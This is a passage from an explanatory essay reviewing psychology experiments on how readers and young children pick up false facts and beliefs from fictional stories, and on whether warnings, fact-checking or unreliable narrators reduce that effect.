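A child who reads picture books should come to believe that caterpillars turn into butterflies but not that frogs turn into princes. *Learning to Learn From Stories* (Walker, Gopnik and Ganea, 2014) uses these examples to introduce what psychologists call the reader's dilemma. Readers have to keep a story's inventions from distorting what they know while still learning what the story can teach them.

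Adults do at least some of this sorting. Readers of the kidnapping story became more inclined to agree that exercise weakens the heart, but presumably they didn't come to believe that Brad was a real person.

### How memory might keep a story apart

The papers Walker and colleagues cite for the dilemma include Potts, St. John and Kirson (1989), who studied how people add new information to what they know about the world. According to Gander and colleagues, this early work attributed compartmentalisation to links in memory between information and the story it came from.

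Compartmentalisation and incorporation should have different effects on recall. Suppose a reader learns from a story what an unfamiliar bird eats. If she has stored this fact with the story, she should recall it more easily among other questions about the story than among questions about geography and sport. If she has stored it with her other knowledge of birds, the surrounding questions should matter much less.

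*The Representation of Fictional Information* reports Gerrig and Prentice's evidence for the two kinds of storage, which came from separate experiments. In the first, the effect on readers' judgements points to incorporation, because a reader who had stored the remark about mental illness only as part of "the story about Brad" could have answered a question about real illness without interference from it. In the second, they found features of compartmentalisation, which would be surprising if readers had simply merged the information with their general knowledge.

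One proposal, called a hybrid representation, is that a single memory connects both to the story and to general knowledge, so either can bring it to mind. But the same average results could appear if readers fully incorporated some claims into general knowledge and kept others entirely within the story. We also can't use the proposal to predict which claims will leave the story unless we know how strong each connection is.

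Gander and colleagues argue that links to a source can't fully explain how people keep fact and fiction apart. An educational picture book may contain both real facts and talking animals, so a child who remembers that a claim came from the book still doesn't know whether it is true. People also know that unicorns are invented without remembering where they learned about them. Memories of fact and fiction also seem to feel much the same. In one study that Gander and colleagues review, people's memories of stories labelled as fact or fiction did not differ in clarity or visual detail. A reader therefore has to rely partly on the content of a claim and the kind of world in which she encountered it.

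### Sorting the sentences of one story

Most of the kidnapping story is easy to sort. Brad's captivity and the actor who helped stage the hoax are context-bound details, and the remarks about mental illness, seat belts and chocolate are context-free.

Some sentences are harder to classify. A character's remark that kidnappings have recently become more common is about society in general, but "recently" refers to the characters' time, and readers have to decide whether the story is set in their own time and country. In some versions Brad's university is Princeton, so a description of the campus would be both part of the story and a claim about a real place. A reader might reasonably believe the description but doubt that any student there was ever kidnapped.

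### Realistic and fantastical worlds

Brad's world closely resembles ours, so readers have little reason to suspect that medicine works differently in it. They have more reason to be suspicious of a story about wizards. In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments with the familiar story-and-quiz method, comparing realistic and unrealistic stories. Participants used less of the misinformation when it came from an unrealistic story.

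The protection seems to be modest. Braasch, Blair and Kreuz, who studied whether readers pick up more errors when they are absorbed in a story, describe making the setting less plausible as "mildly effective". Vaisarova (2014) also concluded in an undergraduate thesis, *Witches, Warlocks, and...Fulgurites?*, that readers may be partly protected from errors in fantasy stories. Some of the protection seemed to come after an answer had come to mind. For instance, a reader might think of "the Atlantic", remember that she got it from a book about witches, and reconsider. If so, the protection would probably weaken as she forgot the book, although Vaisarova could not establish exactly when the difference between genres arises.

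Walker and colleagues told 108 children aged three to five that they would hear "a made up story" about a boy on a camping trip. In the realistic version, the boy travels by car, finds a ladybug and climbs a tree. In the fantastical version, he flies with a magic cape, finds a fairy and talks with the tree. In both versions, he smells a "Popple Flower" and gets the hiccups.

The experimenter then showed each child a photograph of a similar flower. She said she had smelled some of these flowers on her way there and asked whether the child thought she had got the hiccups. The table shows how many children said yes.

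| Age | After the realistic book | After the fantastical book |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 39% |
| 4 | 74% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| All children | 72% | 24% |

The children must have been responding to the boy's other adventures. They remembered the two books about equally well, so memory does not explain the difference. The experimenters also did not seem to give hints through their tone of voice. When Walker and colleagues showed adults short clips of the readings, the adults could not tell which version the experimenter was reading.

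Older children were also more selective. Five-year-olds were much less likely than three-year-olds to apply the flower's effect after the fantastical book, while age made no significant difference after the realistic one. Fazio and Marsh found that older children repeat more of a story's errors, but their test depended on remembering the stories, and older children remember more. Nearly all the children in Walker's study remembered the hiccups, so the differences between ages reflect how they judged the story's world. Experience with fantasy may help children make this judgment. Walker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children with more of it were less likely to apply a fantastical story's solutions to real problems.

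The 48-point gap between the two books doesn't measure leakage, because every group heard about the flower before answering the question. A small pilot study gives a rough baseline. Walker and colleagues asked 14 other children, who heard no story, to sort a picture of the flower causing hiccups as "real" or "pretend", and 12 (86%) called it real. Among children who had heard a book, 67% called it real after the realistic version and 27% after the fantastical one.

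If these figures are comparable, the fantastical book made children doubt a claim they would otherwise have accepted, while the realistic book did not make it more believable. This fits a description of young children as "naïve skeptics" discussed in *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* (Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea, 2018). When young children are unsure whether something in a story is real, they tend to reject it, and they are more likely to call an improbable event impossible than an impossible event possible. This caution can also make them reject true information, so a fantasy about a wizard's garden might be a poor way to teach them which real plants are poisonous.

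### What the reader already thinks of the claim

*Preschoolers' extension and export of information from realistic and fantastical stories* (Weisberg and Hopkins, 2020) did not find this effect of fantasy in another experiment with preschoolers. The experimenters read 120 children a story about a child getting ready for school. In the fantastical version, the cereal box floats off the table and pours out the breakfast. The child also greets a cat called Mittens, who replies with "meow", with human words such as "good morning", or with "chit-chit". Afterwards the experimenters asked every child whether real cats can say "meow", "hello" and "chit-chit".

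The stories had no significant effect on what children said about "meow" or "hello". Of the children who had heard Mittens say "chit-chit", 33% said that real cats can do so, compared with 21% of the others, a leakage of 12 points. Leakage seems to have been greater after the fantastical story, since the published odds ratio implies that 9 of 20 children accepted "chit-chit" after that story and 4 of 20 after the realistic one. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so it is weak evidence that fantasy increases leakage and no evidence that fantasy prevents it.

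One claim may have been much more believable than the other to begin with. Weisberg and Hopkins also asked children who had heard no story to sort pictures, and only 3 of 21 (14%) called a cat saying "chit-chit" real, compared with the 86% who accepted the hiccup flower in the other pilot study. A fantastical setting can reduce belief much more when nearly everyone finds a claim believable than when most children already doubt it. This could explain why one team found a large effect and the other found none, although both pilot groups were small and the experiments also differed in other ways.

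Weisberg and Hopkins also gave the stories to 93 adults, who did not change their minds about any of the three sounds. This doesn't contradict *Amazing Stories*, because an experiment can't show that fantasy reduces leakage if there is none to reduce. But it raises the question of why adults who aren't swayed by a story with a talking cat will repeat a story's claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, sometimes after giving the correct answer two weeks earlier.

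Part of the explanation may be that a quiz makes people produce an answer, whereas Weisberg and Hopkins supplied the claim and asked whether it was true. But this can't fully explain the difference, since students also accepted many of a story's false statements on a true-or-false test. How well people know the fact probably matters more. People hear cats often and would notice at once if one said hello, but they rarely have to think about which ocean is largest. Houts's finding that readers repeat subtle errors more than glaring ones also suggests this. So prior knowledge can keep a claim inside the story, but having the right answer in memory is often not enough.

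The children in this experiment did not seem to confuse the story with reality. Only one of the 11 who said that another cat in the story would also say "chit-chit" said that real cats do, compared with 12 of the 29 who did not extend the sound to the other cat. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a child can follow the rules of an invented world and still judge separately what happens in the real one.

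Adults paid more attention to genre when they judged what else would happen in the story. When Mittens talked, 79% of them expected a second cat to talk in the fantastical story, compared with 38% in the realistic one. Genre made no such difference to the children. Five-year-olds in the flower experiment were already good at deciding what to carry over from a fantasy to the real world. Together, these results suggest that children learn to do that before they learn to use genre to predict what belongs in a fantasy.

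### Talking animals

Children can also come to believe that a story's fantasy is true of the real world. In *Do cavies talk?*, Ganea, Canfield and colleagues (2014) read children picture books about animals that few of the children knew: the cavy (a South American rodent), the oxpecker (a bird that rides on rhinoceroses) and the handfish. Some books described the animals factually. In others, a mother cavy tucks her babies into bed and tells them not to be afraid. A second experimenter then showed the child a photograph of the real animal, said she knew nothing about it, and asked questions such as "Do cavies talk?"

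The table gives the share of human traits that five-year-olds attributed to the real animals.

| Book | Human traits accepted |
|---|---|
| Realistic pictures, factual language | 37% |
| Human-like pictures, factual language | 44% |
| Realistic pictures, human-like language | 60% |
| Human-like pictures, human-like language | 71% |
| No book | 50% |

The language mattered more than the pictures. In the table, the most human-like books raised acceptance by 34 points compared with the most factual books, but by only 21 points compared with no book. Part of the 34-point difference probably comes from factual books correcting what children already tended to think. That difference was clearly significant, while the 21-point one fell just short of significance. Ganea and colleagues tested some of these groups in Boston and others in Toronto, which adds some uncertainty.

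The most human-like books also taught fewer true facts, such as where the animals live and what they eat. Three-year-olds answered 75% of the factual questions correctly after these books, compared with 90% after books with human-like pictures but factual language. The difference was smaller among five-year-olds, who scored 89% and 93%. The most human-like books therefore left children with more false beliefs and less knowledge, the reverse of what the reader's dilemma requires.

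This seems to conflict with the hiccup experiment, in which fantasy made children more careful. Strouse and colleagues suggest that children may have trouble recognising human traits in animals as fantasy because these traits match their own lives. A child who sleeps under a blanket may see nothing odd about a cavy doing the same, but she knows that trees don't talk. Some of the questions were also less clear-cut than a quiz about oceans. Children usually denied that the animals did things like talking but agreed that they had human emotions and social lives, and even an adult might be unsure whether oxpeckers have friends.

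Prior knowledge may explain why children accepted talking cavies more readily than talking cats. Preschoolers know what sounds cats make, so Mittens saying "good morning" did not change what they thought about real cats. They knew almost nothing about cavies, so the book was their main evidence.

A story about animals can also affect how children reason without stating the conclusion they reach. In an experiment described by Strouse and colleagues, Waxman and colleagues told five-year-olds that either dogs or humans have something called "andro" inside them. Children who had read pages from an animal encyclopedia concluded that bears have it too, whether they had been told about dogs or humans. Children who had read about the Berenstain Bears, a family of bears who live like people, reached that conclusion only if they had been told about humans, apparently because they were treating bears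 as a kind of person.

Not every study finds such effects. Geerdts and colleagues used subtler drawings, in which animals had human-like faces but lived in their natural surroundings, and found no difference in the mental traits that children attributed to animals. With only 12 children in each group, they could easily have missed one. Strouse and colleagues report that fantastical settings seem to interfere less with learning physics than with learning biology or solving problems. In *How, when, and what do young children learn from fictional stories?* (2022), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Weisberg and Richert wrote that researchers did not yet understand everything that influences this learning.

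### Whether the plot depends on the claim

The remark about the Atlantic is incidental, since the voyage would go ahead whichever ocean was largest. Because readers are busy following the plot, they might absorb such remarks easily, or they might not remember them at all.

Fazio, Dolan and Marsh (2015), in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, compared these possibilities by presenting the same kind of misleading references in a coherent story or a matched list of sentences. In two experiments, people repeated more of the false information after reading the list, even though they rated the story as more engaging. The proposed explanation is that readers of a story concentrate on how its events fit together, so they remember less about peripheral details such as a mistaken fact.

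This explanation is supported by another finding: people who had to fill in missing letters as they read, which made them focus on individual words, repeated more of the story's errors than people who read it normally. The task made no difference for the list, presumably because its readers were already reading each sentence separately. Reading slowly and attending closely to the wording may therefore help people remember an error without making them more likely to notice that it is wrong.

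If so, a false claim should be more likely to carry over into readers' beliefs when the plot depends on it, because readers have to remember it to understand what happens. *Boston Legal* has such a plot, since the child dies because the EpiPen fails. But these experiments compared stories with lists, not central claims with incidental ones, and readers might also examine a claim more critically when the plot depends on it. A direct test would put the same false claim in two stories, as a passing remark in one and as the key to the ending in the other.

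### How well generality predicts leakage

The distinction between context-free claims and context-bound details works well for clear cases, but partly because of how psychologists define it. General-knowledge quizzes don't include questions about where Brad is, so his captivity can't produce a wrong answer. Readers can still mistake a particular fictional event for a real one if it is realistic enough. Gander and colleagues give the example of a person who remembers a terrorist attack in a spy novel as real.

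More often, a claim leaves the story because the reader generalises from a particular event. The hiccups in the camping story are a context-bound detail, since they literally concern one boy and one flower, yet 72% of the children who heard the realistic version applied them to a woman in front of them. The death of one invented child in *Boston Legal* is not a claim about EpiPens in general, but viewers came to doubt the device. Readers generalise from real events all the time, and often learn from stories this way, so sorting sentences by their wording will miss many of the claims that people take away.

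Generality also doesn't predict which context-free claims change beliefs about the real world. "Cats can say hello" and "cats can say chit-chit" are equally general, but only the second changed what children said about real cats. What the children already thought of the claim was a better predictor, and researchers can easily measure that by asking people who haven't read the story.

To test how much generality itself matters, an experimenter would have to keep the claim the same and vary only how the story presents it. In one version, a character might say that peppermint cures headaches. In the other, his headache would go away after he drank peppermint tea, and nobody would comment on it.

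## Why do readers take up claims from a text they know to be fiction?

A student reads that the Atlantic is the largest ocean in the world and later gives that answer on a quiz. The mistake could have arisen at several points between the reading and the quiz, and psychologists have proposed an explanation for each.

| Moment | What may go wrong | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She understands the sentence | She accepts it automatically and never goes back to reject it | Default acceptance |
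| She compares it with what she knows | The Pacific doesn't come to mind, so she notices no conflict | Failed validation |
| She stores it in memory | She stores nothing to show that it belongs to fiction | Missing link to fiction |
| She answers the quiz | "Atlantic" comes to mind first, or she forgets where she read it | Retrieval and source errors |

A single wrong answer could involve all of these failures. But the explanations make different predictions about which claims people will repeat and who will repeat them.

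### Believing in order to understand

Descartes thought that a person can understand an idea without judging it, and then decide whether it is true. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes an extra step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) supported Spinoza's view in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*.

They compare the mind to a library that labels only its fiction. This saves work if most of the books are factual, but a new novel will pass for non-fiction if somebody interrupts the librarian before she has read and labelled it. Descartes's view suggests a library that labels every book, where the interrupted librarian would see that the novel had no label and say that she didn't know what it was.

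Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people in the same way in two experiments. In the first, 35 students read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the first noun was a nonsense word presented as Hopi. The word "true" or "false" followed most sentences. Sometimes a tone sounded just afterwards, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In the second, women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. On some trials they also had to judge the pitch of a tone. The table shows how often participants later remembered correctly what was true and what was false.

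| What participants judged | Correct without interruption | Correct after interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences | 55% | 35% |
| Genuine smiles | 60% | 65% |
| False smiles | 65% | 35% |

The interruption harmed memory only for false sentences, as Spinoza's view predicts. But mistaken belief accounts for only 12 points of the 20-point drop for those sentences. Students called 33% of the interrupted false sentences true, compared with 21% of the uninterrupted ones. Most of the other 8 points probably came from students pressing a button for sentences they had seen without learning whether they were true, which is the response Descartes's view predicts.

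The experiment with smiles is more relevant to fiction because, half the time, the women learned that a smile was false before they saw it, much as a reader learns from the cover that a book is a novel. The warning made no measurable difference, and Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people may be unable to avoid accepting what they understand. But they analysed only 18 participants, each of whom judged one interrupted false smile with an advance warning and one without. With so few judgements, the warning could have helped considerably without producing a measurable difference.

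In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested whether the effect extends to decisions about people. Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch for the digit 5 among numbers crawling across the screen. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, these distracted participants recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. Undistracted participants recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively, so they disregarded most of the false information, though perhaps not all of it.

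Gerrig applied this idea to literature, arguing that readers believe as they read and have to construct disbelief afterwards. This reverses the poet Coleridge's phrase "willing suspension of disbelief", which implies that disbelief is the normal state and that readers set it aside to enjoy a poem. *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact* takes the same position, concluding from experiments that readers must make a deliberate effort to reject what they learn from literary narratives. On this view, the student accepts the remark about the Atlantic and then makes no effort to reject it, because she wants to know what happens on the voyage.

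But Gilbert's participants learned that a particular statement was false, while a reader who knows that a book is a novel still doesn't know which of its sentences to reject. There is also some evidence that a shortage of attention is not the main problem. In one experiment in *Learning errors from fiction*, students who had been warned about errors read stories in simpler language, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes, but they relied on the stories' errors just as much.

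### Checking against what one knows

Participants in Gilbert's first experiment could not have known anything about twyrins. Their only evidence was the word on the screen, so a student who missed it had no reason to doubt the sentence. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) argued in *You don't have to believe everything you read* that this was a special case, because people usually know something about what they read and can check it as they go.

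Psychologists call this checking validation, and Richter and Singer's *Discourse updating* treats it as a continuous part of reading. Some evidence for it is that people read more slowly when a character they know to be a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. Readers also check assumptions that a text leaves unstated. In one of Singer's experiments, people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. They were then quicker to answer the question "Does water extinguish fire?", presumably because they had already thought of this fact while making sense of the story. In their introduction to a set of papers on validation, Richter and Rapp cite evidence that readers detect conflicts with their knowledge of the world as quickly as they detect a word whose meaning doesn't fit the sentence.

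Richter and colleagues repeated the twyrin experiment with 36 German students, but used claims about real things. People have firm beliefs about some of these claims, such as "Soft soap is edible", but most are unsure about others, such as "Toothpaste contains sulphur". When the students had no firm belief, interruption reduced correct answers about false claims from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert had found. When they had a firm belief, correct answers fell only from 83% to 79%.

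That smaller fall narrowly missed statistical significance, so interruption may have slightly reduced accuracy even for firm beliefs. A second experiment tested 38 students using only claims of the "soft soap" kind. They answered 82% correctly whether or not they had been interrupted, although this time nobody had told them which claims were true. It also made no difference whether they had set out to judge the claims or only to memorise them, which suggests that people check what they read even when they have no particular reason to.

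The best evidence that readers automatically check whether a sentence is true comes from a spelling task. Richter and colleagues showed 32 students three-word sentences, one word at a time, and asked whether the last word was spelled correctly. The task didn't require the students to consider the meaning, but they evidently did. When the spelling was correct, they took 744 milliseconds on average to say "yes" after a true sentence and 893 after a false one. When the spelling was wrong and the right answer was "no", a false sentence delayed them by only 46 milliseconds. The students seem to have recognised the sentence as false and become somewhat inclined to answer "no", which slowed them when the right answer was "yes".

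These results don't fully refute Gilbert, because the students could have accepted each false sentence for an instant before rejecting it. The tone that prompted the spelling judgement sounded 400 milliseconds after the last word appeared, and the students needed more time to respond. But the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that rejection always takes effort. And if acceptance lasts only a fraction of a second when readers have firm knowledge, it can't by itself explain what they write on a quiz several minutes later.

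### Why errors get past the check

In experiments by Fazio and colleagues, readers repeated a story's errors even about facts they had earlier given with the highest level of confidence. This should not happen if readers check what they read so readily.

Richter and colleagues say that knowledge protects readers when it is certain, relevant and accessible. The participants' knowledge of the largest ocean was certain and relevant, so the most likely problem is that it was not accessible while they were reading. Abendroth and Richter describe a model in which words passively activate related memories, and only memories activated strongly enough are used to check the text. "Edible" doesn't fit anything most people associate with soap, but "Atlantic" fits "largest ocean" well because it is a very large ocean, so a reader may never think of the Pacific. The reader also meets the claim in passing,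 in a sentence about somebody's voyage, whereas the students in the spelling task saw three words with no story around them.

A story can also make a falsehood seem natural. In one experiment, 60 students read short historical passages, some of which ended with a false outcome, such as George Washington not being elected the first president. They slowed down at the false outcomes, so they were using what they knew about history. But they slowed down less when the passage had led up to the false outcome, for instance by describing Washington as tired, frail and unwilling to run.

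Absorption in a story is unlikely to be the main reason why readers fail to recall what they know. In the experiments reported in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, people repeated more errors from lists of sentences than from stories.

Readers also check claims against their beliefs, which may be wrong. Abendroth and Richter gave 84 people a version of the spelling task with claims about contested issues such as biofuels. False claims delayed readers' "yes" answers when they contradicted the readers' beliefs, but caused no significant delay compared with true claims when they agreed with those beliefs. The pattern appeared again among 226 people when the researchers controlled for each person's knowledge of the claims. A viewer who already thinks politicians are schemers is therefore unlikely to hesitate over a drama that portrays them that way.

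A reader who notices a conflict may still not resolve it. Richter and colleagues allow that resolving a conflict may take effort even though noticing one does not. The student could hesitate briefly at the mention of the Atlantic and then read on, leaving both oceans in her memory as possible answers. Her quiz answer will then depend on which one she retrieves.

### What comes to mind at the quiz

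Many researchers explain leakage as a failure of source monitoring. On this account, the student remembers the claim about the Atlantic but thinks she learned it at school. This would explain why participants in the 2003 study by Marsh and colleagues often said they had known a story's answers before the experiment.

But forgetting the source can't be the whole explanation. Those same participants were aware that they were using the stories, and in the study by Fazio and Marsh, the children who remembered sources better repeated more errors. A reader may remember the story and think it only reminded her of something she already knew.

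In an experiment reported in *When does source information help?* (2020), people were more likely to accept a statement from a competent source than from a less competent one, but the difference was much larger when they were uncertain about the statement than when they knew it to be true or false. This suggests that remembering that a claim came from a novel should matter most when a reader can't judge the claim for herself.

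A simpler explanation is that the story's answer comes to mind quickly because the reader saw it a few minutes ago. People judge how sure they are of an answer partly by how easily it comes to mind, so she may mistake the effect of recent reading for knowledge. This can happen even if she didn't believe the sentence and remembers where she saw it. It would explain why a person who knows that Edison invented the light bulb might write "Franklin". It would also explain why students learned true and false facts from stories at nearly the same rate, since recent reading makes an answer easier to recall whether or not it is correct.

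Having seen the answer recently does not fully explain the effect, though. In the 2005 study by Marsh and colleagues, people with early Alzheimer's disease had read the stories as recently as everyone else, but the false facts affected them less. Readers also draw false conclusions that the story never states, such as that the Great Red Spot is on Saturn, and in those cases they cannot simply be retrieving an answer they read.

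### Why a repeated claim seems truer

On a true-or-false test, people see the claim again and don't have to retrieve it, so the illusory truth effect, in which repeated statements seem more true, can influence their answers. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated the effect in 1977 by asking students to rate plausible but obscure statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students became more confident in repeated statements, both true and false, while their ratings of new statements did not rise.

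Abendroth and Richter cite a proposal by Brashier and Marsh that may help explain why readers take up claims from fiction. When people judge truth intuitively, they rely on how often statements are true in general, how easily they can process the statement they are judging, and how well it matches what they remember. All three could mislead a reader about the Atlantic. Most of what novelists say about geography is true, the claim is easier to process because she has just read it, and she remembers that the Atlantic is vast.

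One of Gilbert's experiments suggests that reading a false statement quickly may be enough to make some people believe it. Students first learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, such as that it has white fur. They later read some statements about it quickly, without judging them, and judged the same statements about ten seconds afterwards. They correctly rejected 75.5% of the false statements they had just read, compared with 83.1% of those they had not. For true statements, quick reading raised correct answers from 91.6% to 95.9%. Gilbert and colleagues inferred that the students had accepted each statement simply by understanding it. But the students might instead have stayed neutral on the first reading and then found the statement more believable because it was familiar.

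When students had judged a statement the first time they saw it instead of only reading it, they became more accurate the second time, even when the statement was false. So repetition doesn't always make a falsehood more believable. Much seems to depend on whether people stop to consider a statement when they first see it, which someone reading a novel for pleasure rarely does.

### A memory marked as fiction

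People usually keep fact and fiction apart, and a good theory should explain their successes as well as their mistakes. Gander and colleagues propose three ways people keep the two apart.

One way to tell whether a remembered detail is fictional is to reason from its content. Someone who remembers a flying broom can conclude that it was fictional because brooms don't fly. This reasoning is slow and conscious, and it fails when the invention is realistic. Another way is to identify the source, for example by remembering that the broom was in a Harry Potter book and knowing that the book is a novel. This fails when people misremember the source, and it doesn't settle the question when the source mixes fact and invention.

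Neither method explains how people know that unicorns are invented, since unicorns are not physically impossible and people can know this without recalling a source. Gander and colleagues therefore suggest that memory can hold a direct link between the unicorn and the concept of fiction. A person forms this link unconsciously when she learns about unicorns and believes them to be invented, and it later keeps her from acting as if they exist. If she was distracted at the time, the link may be weak or missing. Gander and colleagues, like Gilbert, assume that people take information as fact unless something marks it as fiction.

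The remark about the Atlantic could get past all three safeguards. It is plausible, it comes from a book that also contains true geography, and a reader who takes it for ordinary background has no reason to link it to fiction. But nobody has measured these links directly. If our only evidence that a link is missing is that a reader made a mistake, we can't use the missing link to explain the mistake. The framework also fits this example less well than it fits unicorns, because Gander and colleagues distinguish fictional information from false information. A reader who spots the error will probably remember it as a mistake rather than as part of an imaginary world.

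However, the framework makes testable predictions. One is that people's memory for whether something was fictional should be unrelated to their memory for where they learned it. Another is that distracting people with a second task during the quiz should interfere with reasoning about content but not with the link, while distracting them during reading should interfere with forming the link but not with later reasoning about content. Gilbert distracted people only while they were taking information in, so his results could mean either that they failed to reject what they had accepted or that they failed to form such a link.

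### Different explanations for different claims

The evidence for default acceptance is strongest for claims about which readers know nothing, such as what "twyrin" means. Default acceptance might also explain why children who knew little about cavies came to think these animals have human traits. But children have good reason to trust what adults read to them, and most of what people hear about an unfamiliar animal is true, so it is hard to tell whether children accept such claims automatically or because trusting the source is usually sensible.

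Validation best explains why claims that contradict familiar knowledge, such as that cats can say "hello", so rarely leave the story.

Most of the quiz experiments use false facts that are at least slightly familiar and not obviously wrong. For these, the evidence favours the explanation that the right answer doesn't come to mind while people are reading, and the wrong one comes to mind too easily when they take the quiz. Forgetting the source may also contribute, especially after a delay, but it can't be essential if people give a story's answer even when they know it came from the story.

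The evidence is least decisive for opinions, such as agreement with the claim that exercise weakens the heart. A half-point shift on a nine-point scale could come from familiarity, or from a reader treating a character's remark as weak evidence. A reader who is weighing evidence should shift only if she thinks the character or the novelist might know something about hearts, whereas familiarity should shift her even if she thinks the character is ignorant.

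## Can warnings, fact-checking or distrust of the narrator prevent it?

Telling readers that a story contains errors does little to stop them from repeating those errors. Readers repeat fewer errors when they correct the text as they go, and film viewers repeat fewer when someone tells them which claim is wrong and what the truth is. Some measures that sound helpful, such as giving people more time, make the problem worse.

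### Extra time and attention

When researchers slowed down the presentation of stories, people repeated more of the stories' errors on a later quiz, even though they had more time to notice them. This surprised the researchers, because a slower pace often reduces other kinds of false memory. But a student who answers "Atlantic" when asked for the largest ocean is correctly remembering what the story said, and extra time with that sentence probably helps her remember it.

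Drawing attention to a claim can backfire in a similar way. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, gave people stories with true and false claims, some about familiar facts and some about obscure ones, and highlighted claims that readers needed to check. People then repeated more of the errors, even about well-known facts. Because the highlighting had already shown readers which claims to check, Eslick and colleagues attributed the result to a failure to check them. For example, a reader who sees "the Atlantic, the largest ocean in the world" highlighted may think of the Pacific if she asks herself whether the claim is right, but if she just looks at the words for longer, she will only remember them better.

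Something similar happens in eyewitness experiments, in which people see an event, read a misleading account of it, and then answer questions about what they saw. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* found that people were more likely to report the account's errors after the researchers emphasised critical details.

A single report of a backfire may be noise. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports a link between how reliably researchers measured belief and cases in which people believe a misconception more after someone corrects it. Highlighting is not a correction, though, and the results for slower presentation and for eyewitnesses are in the same direction as Eslick's.

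### General warnings

In the first two experiments of *Learning errors from fiction*, warning students did not make them rely less on a story's errors. Simplifying the prose for readers of about 11 or 12 did not help either. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, report that warnings failed whether given before or after reading.

The students had plenty of reasons to be suspicious, so the warning probably failed because they still had to work out which of the many sentences was wrong while following a plot. A warning might help more if it changed how people read. In a 2020 experiment, readers were less influenced by the errors in a story when researchers had asked them to reflect on their own susceptibility to inaccurate information.

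General warnings help eyewitnesses much more than they help readers of fiction. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024) reports that telling witnesses a later account may be unreliable can significantly reduce its effect on their memory. One likely reason is that a witness can ignore the account and rely on her own memory of the event. A student who reads a novel and then takes a general-knowledge quiz has no single earlier experience to rely on. She may also not think to discount the novel, because a question about oceans, for example, does not mention the story.

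### A narrator nobody should trust

An author can also give readers reasons for doubt inside the story. In the quiz experiment with 72 students, the reliable narrators were serious and had good memories, and the unreliable ones were forgetful and irresponsible. For two more experiments, the same researchers then wrote a new story whose narrator, Wanda, either knew her subject and had an excellent memory, or had barely studied it and tended to leave out or invent details.

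| Story's false facts that students gave or accepted | Credible narrator | Non-credible narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, 72 students | 40.6% | 32.3% |
| Quiz, 52 students | 53.4% | 39.4% |
| True-or-false test, 105 students | 70.9% | 57.6% |

All three differences are statistically significant, but students still picked up a lot of information from a narrator with a bad memory. An unreliable narrator reduced leakage from about 36 points to about 28, measured against the neutral stories in the first experiment.

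Perhaps the students did not distrust the non-credible Wanda very much. In the second experiment, they rated their trust in her at 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the believability of her facts at 4.0, the midpoint. The kind of unreliability may matter too. In the first experiment's story about a medical student, a careless narrator reduced errors by 13.9 points compared with a diligent one. In its story about a sea voyage, an oddball narrator reduced them by only 2.8 points compared with a thoughtful and kind one. The researchers suggested that readers respond more to a lack of expertise than to a strange personality. They had too few answers to test this properly, which is partly why they focused on Wanda's expertise in the later experiments.

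They also made it very hard to miss. A full page about Wanda came before the story, and she mentioned her memory throughout. Novelists are usually subtler. In other research, a note that a minor character was untrustworthy mostly did not change what readers inferred from his remarks.

The narrator's credibility made no significant difference to how many true facts students got right, which suggests that readers did not simply discount everything a poor narrator told them. Doubt seems to have led some of them to rely on their own knowledge instead. In the second experiment, after reading a false reference, students answered correctly 25% of the time when Wanda was not credible and 13% when she was. This explanation is tentative because the first experiment did not find the same effect.

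### Correcting the story while reading

In the third experiment of *Learning errors from fiction*, students pressed a key each time they noticed an error. They repeated fewer errors on the quiz, although Rapp and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. In a summary of the experiments for the website OnFiction, Dreyer (2013) writes that students still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed.

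This figure overstates the stories' influence, because the 72 students gave the same wrong answers almost as often when the stories had never mentioned them. The stories may still have had some influence, since someone who notices an error usually knows the right answer and should hardly ever give the wrong one. But most of the remaining leakage must have come from errors the students didn't notice.

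*Validation of illustrated texts* describes an experiment in which people read short texts one sentence at a time and judged whether each sentence was consistent with the earlier ones. They missed nearly half of the inconsistencies, even though the researchers had warned them to expect some. The texts contained everything they needed to make these judgments, whereas a reader who checks a story against the real world has to remember the relevant facts. Marsh and Yang (2017) add that checking a story against real-world knowledge may be superficial.

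Rapp and colleagues thought that readers would do better if they had to find the right answer as well as notice the wrong one. They used a version of the kidnapping story that covered 16 topics. To check beforehand that students knew the truth about these topics, they showed a separate group a true and a false version of each claim. These students chose the true one 92% of the time on average.

Even so, 28 students who read the kidnapping story in the ordinary way misjudged 29% of the topics on which it had been wrong. They misjudged 15% of the topics on which it had been right, the same as students who had read an unrelated detective story. Another 28 students read the kidnapping story with a pencil and instructions to correct any inaccurate facts. They misjudged 18% of the topics on which it had been wrong and 14% of those on which it had been right.

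These were separate experiments, and the improvement from one to the other was not statistically reliable. Rapp and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment, in which they randomly assigned 96 students to read normally, highlight errors, or correct them. They also removed the characters' arguments for the false claims, which probably explains why the students made fewer mistakes overall.

| What students did | Wrong judgements after a false claim | Wrong judgements after a true claim |
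|---|---|---|
| Read normally | 19.5% | 9.4% |
| Highlighted errors | 12.5% | 12.5% |
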